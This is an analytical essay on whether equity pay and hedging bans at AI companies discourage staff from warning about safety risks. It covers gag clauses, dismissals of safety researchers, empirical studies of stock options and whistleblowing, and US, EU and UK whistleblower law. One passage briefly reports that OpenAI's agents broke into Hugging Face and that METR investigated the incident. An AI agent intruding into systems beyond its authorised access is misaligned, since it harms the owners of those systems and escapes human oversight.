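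Companies still differ in what they promise. The AI Safety Index, a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, scores companies on whether they have clearly stated that their agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. Nine months later, some Google researchers learned the terms of agreements they had already signed.

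### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Some British contracts at Google DeepMind forbid staff to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. Two researchers who had resigned over the company's military work drew attention to the clause on 21 October 2026. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that London research engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC why she left, despite the restrictions in her contract. She said colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers.

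Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. He wrote that it banned criticism "forever" and made no exception for legally protected whistleblowing. He had objected to it in a formal disclosure in September and said that nothing had changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

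After Liguori's interview, current employees checked their contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. Two spoke anonymously to The Washington Post, which also reviewed a contract. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one of the two argued that the public often learns about AI's harms only because people inside the companies speak.

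Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the restriction would end when they left. New hires still may not criticise the company while they work there.

The employees wanted Google to amend existing contracts. Google did not say whether it would, and no later change is publicly known. A researcher who joined in 2024 therefore has the executive's assurance, but the old clause is still in her contract. If Google's management changes its mind in five years, she would have to argue in court that the assurance was binding.

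She might win, since British whistleblowing law voids such a clause to the extent it would stop a protected disclosure. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable and concluded its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". A clause like this can deter someone even if a court would reject it, because she would first have to pay a lawyer and risk losing.

Kirsch wrote that his colleagues were scared to speak about AI safety and the use of AI in warfare because their contracts forbade public criticism (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). Google replied that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. But internal channels do not help an employee whose managers have already heard the objection and gone ahead anyway.

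Alphabet's hedging ban covers the same people, and none of them is reported to have complained about it. This is some evidence that gag clauses matter more to staff, but employees may find it easier to object to a gag clause than to admit they are worried about their shares.

### The risk of losing the job

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

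Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed he was really fired for repeatedly warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni thought OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

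OpenAI denied this in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. The company said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. It gave few details because it generally keeps employment matters private. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, found the explanations unconvincing. He noted that the researchers said OpenAI had given each of them a different reason in simultaneous meetings, and that later reporting traced the dismissals to a leak investigation.

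Neither outsiders nor most of OpenAI's staff can tell who is right. Wang warned those who remained that if they "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups", they could be next. Even if the company had good grounds, it has not disclosed them, so employees cannot be sure which conduct is safe. In April 2024 it had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, and Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody had made clear what information was involved.

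The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of such uncertainty. Suppose a colleague raises her estimate of the chance that she would be dismissed for a public warning from 10% to 30%. With the 20,000 shares and a 20% fall in the price, her expected cost rises by $132,800, which offsets four-fifths of what she would save by hedging all her vested shares.

The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 offers better evidence about which risk people feared. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to let their staff warn the public. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, which had already promised not to cancel vested equity. Anonymity makes dismissal less likely, but a signer's shares would fall just as far if investors took the letter seriously. The four current OpenAI employees apparently worried more about their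 jobs or reputations than about the share price. The letter can't show how many others didn't sign because they worried about the share price.

Public criticism does not always end a career. Neel Nanda signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and he still leads a research team there. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left OpenAI before they signed, now work at Anthropic. Suppose a new employer replaced all the unvested equity that the employee in the first illustration might forfeit. Her expected cost would fall from $664,000 to $249,000, and a hedge on her vested shares would remove two-thirds of that remaining cost. But well-known researchers are the most likely to receive such an offer.

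Google DeepMind has used noncompete clauses in Britain that bar some departing staff from joining a competitor for up to 12 months while it continues to pay them, according to HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025). TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that Google told Business Insider it uses the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. California, where Google is based, does not enforce such clauses. A year's salary would make it easier for a researcher to resign and speak, but she would lose a year of work in a field that changes every few months.

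Employees can reduce the risk of dismissal by acting together. About 600 Google employees signed a petition against classified military work in April 2026, and a company can hardly dismiss 600 people for signing. In May, DeepMind workers asked for union recognition and an individual right to refuse projects they morally object to, and permission to hedge their equity would not have given them either.

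### What remains when a company drops its gag clauses

A company can remove a gag clause quickly and easily. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause the same month Kokotajlo described his refusal, and Google announced better terms for new hires 13 days after Liguori's interview. Such changes don't remove price risk, because an employee freed from every gag clause still owns shares that may lose value if she criticizes the company and people believe her.

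Price risk can be the only financial tie for someone who has already left. She has no job to lose and no unvested equity, so the formula reduces to d(1 − h)V. If she holds $830,000 of vested shares and speaking lowers their price by 20%, she loses $166,000 without a hedge and nothing with a full hedge. The people best placed to warn the public are often former employees, so a restriction that still applies to the shares after they leave, as OpenAI's does, matters more than the first illustration suggests.

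Hedging can also make a difference to someone who still has a job to lose, because removing even a smaller tie can be enough if she is already close to speaking out. Suppose the employee in the first illustration would accept an expected loss of up to $500,000 to warn the public. Without a hedge, her expected loss is $664,000 and she stays quiet. Fully hedging her vested shares reduces that loss by only a quarter, but this brings it down to $498,000, so she speaks.

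This reply has two weaknesses. First, a hedging ban is itself a contract term, so a company could waive it as easily as a gag clause. Second, some gag clauses have proved hard to remove completely. Google's older contracts still contain them, and Kokotajlo still had confidentiality obligations after OpenAI's reforms. A former employee who had fully hedged her equity could say that she thinks a model is dangerous, but she might not be free to reveal the test results that convinced her.

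The other weakness is that a warning may hardly move the price. OpenAI's valuation rose more than tenfold in the two years or so around its most public disputes with safety staff. It might have risen further without them, but a former employee who kept her vested equity through those years probably made a great deal of money, whatever she said about the company. If she had sold it all forward in May 2024 to criticise OpenAI without a financial interest, she would have given up that gain.

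## Does holding equity make employees less likely to speak?

The three views of hedging bans depend on whether employees who own part of their company are less likely to report problems there. No known study has measured this at an AI company. Accounting researchers have studied a similar question, because employees often notice when a company exaggerates its profits, and those who own shares or options lose money when the truth comes out.

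### Stock options and silence about false accounts

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal compared companies whose shareholders had sued them over misreported finances with companies in a database of executive pay that had faced no such allegation. The study covered 784 lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). The researchers measured the stock options each company gave its ordinary employees as a percentage of all its shares.

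In the results summarised by Posner (2016), misreporting companies where an employee went to a regulator or the press had granted ordinary staff options on an average of 1.37% of the shares during the misreporting. Companies where no employee did so had granted 2.44%, or 78% more. The proportional gap was similar for all the options that employees held, which covered 3.47% of the shares where someone spoke and 6.14% where nobody did.

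Companies also granted more options while they were misreporting, equal to 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the other companies. The researchers suggested that managers might be trying to discourage whistleblowing. But the misreporting companies were already granting 2.17% before they began misreporting, so if grants at the other companies were steady, nearly two-thirds of the gap already existed. This weakens the claim that managers use options to discourage whistleblowing, though options could still have that effect when a company grants them for ordinary reasons, such as recruitment.

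Options and silence could also be correlated without one causing the other. The same researchers found that companies with arrogant cultures were more likely both to misreport and to pay staff in stock. If employees at such companies are also afraid to speak, companies that grant more options would have fewer whistleblowers even if the options didn't affect anyone's decision to speak. Rajgopal attributed employees' silence during a scandal at the bank Wells Fargo to fear of losing their jobs.

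In the paper, the researchers call their evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe why any employee spoke or kept quiet. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published commentary, makes the same criticism and calls some of the results puzzling. Rajgopal was less cautious in the university's announcement, saying that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing.

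The figures are also averages for whole companies. They do not reveal whether the people who spoke had many options or none.

Even if options do keep people quiet, a hedge might not help them speak. An option holder who exposes a fraud risks both a fall in the share price and forfeiture of the options. A hedge covers only the first risk, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

Later research gives some support to the idea that options affect how ordinary staff behave. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies which gave ordinary employees more options also did more to manage their reported earnings. They did this through business decisions, such as cutting spending to reach a profit target, rather than through accounting adjustments. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company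 more closely. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the pattern, which makes it more likely that the options themselves matter. However, the study did not measure whether employees spoke up.

Equity could also make employees more likely to speak, because fraud does more damage the longer it lasts, so employees who own stock should want to stop it early. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents this argument but cites research against it, including a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman that found a similar problem with unrestricted stock, which the holder is free to sell. But research based on shareholder lawsuits cannot fully test the prediction, because it only includes frauds that became public. It would miss any frauds that managers corrected after employees with equity quietly persuaded them to.

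### How much difference a large reward makes

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines who exposes fraud and why. The researchers began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed small companies and weak cases, which left 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. For each one, they read roughly 800 news articles to find out who had first exposed it.

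In 64 of the 216 cases, the company itself revealed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10%, and the SEC 7%.

Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and US law lets a person who exposes fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million.

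These percentages imply only about 17 healthcare cases, of which employees exposed seven. The difference was still statistically significant, and remained so when the researchers controlled for other differences between industries. However, it is a difference in the employees' share of exposed frauds, not in the chance that an employee who sees a fraud will report it. If journalists and investors scrutinized healthcare less closely, the employees' share would rise even if no more of them spoke up.

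The study is good evidence that money can influence the decision to speak. It is weaker evidence that hedging would do so, because receiving a $46.7 million reward is very different from avoiding a loss. An employee who has fully hedged her vested shares gains no money by speaking and may still lose her job. Of the whistleblowers the researchers could name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous.

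The researchers also tested whether people with a financial stake in a company's shares were more likely to expose its frauds. They first counted only investors, analysts and auditors, then added employees at companies where the average option holding was above $6,699, and found no significant effect either way. This is some evidence against the hope that equity makes employees more likely to expose fraud. It provides little evidence about whether equity silences them, because the test grouped them with outside professionals.

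Employees at the companies in this research held much less stock than employees at AI companies do. Their average holdings were below $6,699 at three-quarters of the companies, while OpenAI's stock pay has averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the time a fraud was revealed. A fall of that size would cost someone with $6,699 of shares $1,340, and someone with $1.5 million of shares $300,000. An effect that was weak in the older data could therefore be strong at OpenAI. But wealth may also make people freer to speak, because someone who has already sold $5 million of shares can afford to lose her salary.

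Most safety warnings would probably cause a smaller fall than 20%. Lawyers tend to sue when a share price drops, so frauds that had little effect on the price are less likely to be in the sample. Investors in a fraudulent company have also paid too much because it misled them, while a safety researcher may tell them something they have already heard or don't think will affect profits.

### Public warnings from staff at AI companies

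The 13 signers of the Right to Warn letter of June 2024 asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. None of these requests would reduce the price risk of employees' equity. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes the signers' statement that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation".

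The pattern of who signed by name is consistent with this. According to AIWI, four of the five current employees stayed anonymous, but only two of the eight former employees did. Former OpenAI staff could own just as much vested equity as current staff, and its price would fall by the same percentage after a damaging letter, but they no longer had a job there to lose. This is only weak evidence, since it covers just 13 people.

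The much larger letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, instead asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The signers wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down together if that became necessary. The Decoder pointed out that they did not ask for a pause.

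*Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved on the first day. Of the 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Most of the signers presumably owned equity in their employers.

The signers' employers approved of the letter, so it does not show whether equity stops people from speaking about danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who signed was agreeing with her managers, so she had little reason to fear for her job.

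She had little reason to fear for her shares either. If every company slowed down together, none would lose ground to a competitor, and a company already ahead might benefit. A request for tools that may never be used is also unlikely to alarm investors. Anthropic's shares sold for $25.91 in the April tender and $83 in the November listing, so other news more than made up for any value the letter took off them.

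A signature is weak evidence of what a person would do if it required a greater sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, Sofia Liguori, Andreas Kirsch and Jasmine Wang all signed by name alongside senior executives. By the end of October, Coxon, Liguori and Kirsch had resigned in protest and OpenAI had dismissed Wang.

The anonymous signatures are more informative. Even with their employers' approval, 267 people, or 24% of the signatories, withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, or may not have trusted their managers to stay supportive. Whatever their reasons, a hedge would hardly have helped, because the letter's effect on the share price did not depend on whether their names appeared.

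A few signers went further than the letter. Swante Scholz of Google, one of 70 people who added public comments, wrote that he worried his own company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. That is closer to a warning that could cost the speaker money, but Google staff can sell vested shares in ordinary trading windows, so he may have had little to lose from a fall in the share price.

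Comparing the companies' totals would also be misleading. Far more people signed at Anthropic, where staff could not freely sell their equity, than at Google, where they could. The difference is probably due to Anthropic hiring many people who care about AI risk and its leaders signing prominently, rather than to price risk making people speak.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned in September, two months before any of it would have vested. Huamani (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and resigned because he was concerned that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly.

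The size of Coxon's grant is not public, but a hypothetical example shows how much an employee can lose by leaving before any stock vests. Suppose a company grants a researcher $2 million of stock that vests evenly over four years, except that nothing vests until the end of the first six months. If she leaves after four months, she gets nothing, but if she stays two more months, she keeps $250,000 of stock. Axios contrasted Coxon with Google researchers who resigned after years of work and presumably kept their vested stock.

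His case shows that the prospect of forfeiting equity does not hold everyone back. It provides almost no evidence about price risk at Anthropic, because he left without owning any of its shares. He still owned OpenAI stock, and his warning covered the whole industry, so he spoke despite some price risk there. But he told Axios that he was worried about what pressure to race would do in future and had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, so he was not revealing a hidden fault. The site counted more than 115 million views of his post within about a day, and Anthropic still completed its listing ten weeks later. A general warning can apparently spread very widely without doing much visible harm to a company's value.

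Outsiders can't tell from public warnings how many employees stayed silent. Suppose four employees of a company publicly warn about its models in a year. They could be one in five of the employees with serious concerns, if there were 20, or one in 50, if there were 200. Outsiders would need to know about the silent employees to tell whether equity, fear of dismissal or doubt had stopped them.

### What staff say they fear

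An anonymous survey can reach some of those silent employees. Wilson and colleagues describe one in which AI staff either did not know how to report concerns or feared retaliation. They quote only a few answers and do not give the number of respondents or any percentages, so readers cannot tell how common these fears are.

One respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such consequences differ from price risk and the sudden loss of unvested equity. A manager annoyed by a warning might give the employee a worse review, a duller project or a smaller grant next year. A hedge on shares the employee already owns would not make up for any of these.

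Another respondent thought that telling journalists anonymously might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern. A hedge could matter more in that case, because if nobody identifies the employee, she keeps her job and her unvested shares, and a fall in the share price is the only financial risk left. If she held the 20,000 shares from the earlier illustration and the price fell 20%, she would lose $332,000, and a hedge on her vested half would save $166,000 of it. But buying the hedge shortly before the leak could be insider trading, and the trade could help her employer identify her.

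Journalists have raised the risk of employees forfeiting equity more often than the risk of its price falling. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could then lose lucrative future payouts. This is a reasonable inference from how equity pay works, but not a finding about what employees think.

AIWI has been running a larger survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It includes questions about what stops them from speaking up. AIWI has promised a report but had published no results by June 2026.

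The survey protects respondents by making every question optional, including the name of their employer, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies. These protections probably encourage honest answers, but they make it harder to detect the effect of equity, because a researcher would need to know roughly how much equity each person owns and how much of it they could sell. People with a complaint may also be more likely to respond. Employees may not know what influences them. The Google executive who rarely thought about the share price could answer a survey truthfully and still be biased.

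### How to isolate the effect of a hedge

A decisive test would compare employees who do similar work and face the same risk of dismissal but whose wealth depends on the share price to different degrees. It would also need to measure something more common than public whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute found no new publicly reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI or Anthropic between its summer 2025 assessment and the next one.

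Suppose that one employee in 1,000 gives a public warning each year, and that allowing employees to hedge would double that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would have to follow about 47,000 employees for a year, half of whom could hedge. That is almost nine times the 5,300 people Anthropic employs.

Internal judgements are much more frequent. Before each release, a company could ask several evaluators to read the same test results separately and say whether they would delay the model. The company would have to use their answers in the real decision, because a mere exercise would not affect the value of their shares.

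The company could then choose half of the evaluators at random and pay for a hedge on their vested shares. It would set up the hedge before they saw any results and would not let them change it. Both groups would keep the same jobs, contracts and unvested equity, so a lasting difference between the groups' recommendations would probably come from the hedge.

If unhedged evaluators recommend a delay in 30% of cases and hedged ones in 40%, the company would need about 356 independent judgements from each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are stricter than others. If each evaluator judges 20 cases and the correlation between her answers is 0.1, the company would need 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many judgements, or about 1,032 from 52 evaluators in each group. A company without 104 suitable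 people could run the study jointly with others.

The same experiment could compare hedging with job protection. The company would promise half the evaluators in each group that they would keep their unvested equity if it dismissed them. If the promise changed their recommendations and the hedge did not, that would support the view that hedging bans matter little. If the hedge made evaluators more willing to delay a release, that would support the view that unhedged equity biases safety decisions. Someone would still have to check whether the extra delays were justified, because a hedged evaluator might be less bothered by delaying a good product.

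Past share sales offer a cheaper but less exact test. In OpenAI's October 2025 tender, staff could sell only after meeting a two-year requirement. A researcher could compare safety staff who had just passed two years with those who had nearly reached it. The two groups would have similar experience and duties, but only the first could reduce their exposure to the share price by selling. That group should include everyone who was allowed to sell, whether or not they did, because those who sold may already have been more worried about the company.

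Anthropic's lock-up makes it possible to compare the same people before and after they can sell more of their shares. Staff can sell another 35% after the company's first results since listing, early in 2027. Suppose Anthropic's evaluators recommend a delay in 30% of cases before that date and 38% afterwards, while evaluators at Google, who could sell all along, go from 28% to 33%. Judging by Google's rise, five points of Anthropic's eight-point rise would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because models everywhere had become more dangerous. The other three points could be the effect of being able to sell more shares.

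Both comparisons would probably overestimate the effect of hedging. An employee who sells $1 million of shares has cash to live on if she loses her job, while one who hedges them still has to wait for her money. Outsiders could not make either comparison on their own, because only the companies know which employees could sell and what each of them recommended.

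## What whistleblower law protects and what it leaves exposed

Whistleblower law can make up for only some of what an employee loses by speaking, so equity can still give her a reason to keep quiet. A company that dismisses her for a protected report may have to give back her job and lost pay, and perhaps the shares she forfeited. But no whistleblower law in the United States, the European Union or Britain is known to compensate her for a fall in the price of shares she still owns.

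The table lists the main laws that apply or might soon apply to AI staff, as of December 2026.

| Law | What she may report | Whom she may tell | What she can receive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower programme | Securities violations | The SEC | An award; reinstatement and double back pay | In force |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Violations of any law | A government agency or her employer | Reinstatement, lost pay and damages | In force |
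| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from AI; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities or her employer | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees | In force since January 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Serious dangers from AI; breaches of federal law; security weaknesses | Federal agencies, Congress or her employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Not enacted |
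| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of the AI Act | Her employer or an authority; sometimes the public | Compensation under national law | In force for AI since August 2026 |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Dangers to health or safety, crimes, breaches of legal duties | Her employer or a regulator; sometimes the press | Compensation with no upper limit | In force |

### Securities law and the complaint about OpenAI

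Only the SEC's programme pays people for reporting. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC gives the person 10% to 30% of the money collected. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people between 2012 and mid-2025. That averages about $5 million per person, but only about 34 people a year received an award.

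A company could violate securities law by telling investors that a dangerous model had passed a safety test it had failed, but the model's danger is not in itself a violation. The ban on securities fraud covers private companies too, so such a violation could occur at OpenAI as well as at Anthropic. Since its listing, Anthropic has also been subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects staff at listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, even if only to a supervisor.

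SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation. The SEC can fine a company for an agreement that discourages reports even if nobody stayed quiet because of it. The agency brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

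Anonymous OpenAI employees wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024 about their non-disclosure agreements. According to Nicodemus of Compliance Week, they alleged that the agreements discouraged staff from reporting securities violations, made them give up their right to whistleblower awards, and required them to tell the company about contacts with regulators. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley's office obtained the letter and that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The SEC is not publicly known to have taken any enforcement action over the complaint. It rarely discusses investigations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the complaint or never pursued it.

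Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 8 August 2024. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024) lists the five subjects they wanted him to address by 22 August:

- the telephone line on which staff could raise concerns
- the employee handbook and what employees had said about it
- a letter to senators about the company's non-disparagement terms
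- changes to safety procedures after a rushed release
- the board's audit committee and a new conflicts policy

No public reply is known. Transformer reported that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October, but it is unclear whether the letter influenced that decision.

### California's two laws

Most staff at the leading AI companies work in California. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code their most important existing protection. It covers employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to the government or within the company. It also bars company policies that prevent such reports.

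Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. LawAI gives the example of a tester who finds that a model can help someone make biological weapons. If the company releases the model anyway and she tells the government, the section protects her only if the release was illegal.

SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, partly fills that gap. It protects reports of a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in one of several listed ways, such as through a biological weapon or a loss of control over the model. A model that gave terrorists expert help with ordinary explosives might kill hundreds of people without meeting this definition.

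SB 53 protects employees who report such risks only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety staff should qualify, but an engineer who hears about a failed test from a colleague may not. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

Trade secret law also limits what an employee can reveal. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if she does so to report a suspected violation of law. A tester who hands over logs to show that a model is dangerous may therefore have less protection if she can't point to a suspected violation.

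Congress could override parts of SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, would bring state safety laws for frontier models under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill had not passed by the start of December.

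### The federal bill

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law was broken. It would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress.

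Bullock and Arnold point out that it would not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups. It therefore probably would not have helped the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 if, as the company alleged, they shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

The bill protects an employee who reports a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to remove this condition. They argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They also note that the bill would not protect an employee's visa, so a foreign researcher might lose the right to live in the country before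 winning her case.

Employers could not use a confidentiality agreement to override the bill's protections. But they could still ask staff to sign one, and an employee who doesn't know it is unenforceable may stay quiet. Gitau and colleagues propose copying Rule 21F-17 into the bill to prevent this.

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a July vote to begin Senate debate on the defence bill failed, 50 to 46. Congress had not settled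 the final version of that bill by 1 December. If the protections don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law, including, since 2 August 2026, the AI Act. The authority that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends these deadlines to American lawmakers. The Directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. But an employee who relies on the AI Act must report a breach of the Act, and a model can be dangerous without breaching it.

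Under British law, an employee may report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law, as long as she reasonably believes that reporting it is in the public interest. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement to the extent that it would stop her. Google DeepMind's London staff could rely on this against their lifetime ban on criticism, but only when they disclose information. Someone who just calls the company reckless may still breach her contract.

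### What company policies promise about equity

Companies also make their own promises to employees. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy that forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. The announcement does not mention equity. Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. According to AIWI, other violations of law are covered by policies that were not public.

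Both companies gave assurances about vested equity in 2024, but neither is known to have promised to let a whistleblower keep unvested equity after dismissal, or to compensate her if her warning lowered the share price. If OpenAI excluded her from a tender offer because of her report, it might violate its ban on retaliation, but she would have to prove that her report was the reason.

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information.

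### Forfeited shares and fallen prices

US law is unsettled on whether an employee can recover forfeited equity. Neither existing whistleblower laws nor the federal bill mentions it explicitly. Gitau and colleagues think an employee could probably reclaim vested equity under the bill and might be able to include unvested equity in back pay. But courts have called such losses speculative, and a California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not "wages". Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the bill covers the cancellation of equity and want a sentence added to settle it. Ganz and Koch are more optimistic about existing law, but they also helped write the other two analyses, so the three opinions are not independent.

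Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% was equity. If a court counted only cash, double back pay for one year would be about $480,000 to $620,000, close to an engineer's full pay with the equity at its original value. But Anthropic's share price more than tripled between its April tender and its November listing. With a rise like that, the same award would replace only 38% to 57% of what she had lost.

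If a whistleblower's warning lowers the price of shares she keeps, the bill probably would not compensate her, because the company's retaliation did not cause the loss. Its relief clause, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, would restore the seniority an employee would have had "but for the violation". Her shares would have fallen when investors heard her warning even if her employer had not dismissed her. The same reasoning should apply under Sarbanes-Oxley, which is supposed to make an employee whole, and under the European and British laws.

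The one likely exception is a loss caused by retaliation. Suppose OpenAI retaliated against a whistleblower by keeping her out of a tender in which she could have sold 5,000 shares at $100, and the price then fell to $60. She might be able to claim the $200,000 she lost by not selling. The bill also covers retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", so a former employee might be able to make the same claim.

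Stronger protection against retaliation would increase the proportion of a whistleblower's expected cost that a hedge removes. The employee in the earlier example has 20,000 shares, and her public warning lowers the price by 20% and carries a 50% chance of dismissal. The table shows the proportion removed by a full hedge on her vested shares if she can also sue for her forfeited shares at their new price of $66.40, ignoring legal costs and delay.

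| Chance of recovering forfeited shares | Expected cost of speaking | Part the hedge removes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $664,000 | 25% |
| 50% | $498,000 | 33% |
| Certain | $332,000 | 50% |

Good whistleblower law would therefore halve her expected cost, leaving only price risk. The argument that hedging bans matter little because dismissal costs so much more is strongest where whistleblowers have little legal protection.

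### Whether a hedging ban could break these laws

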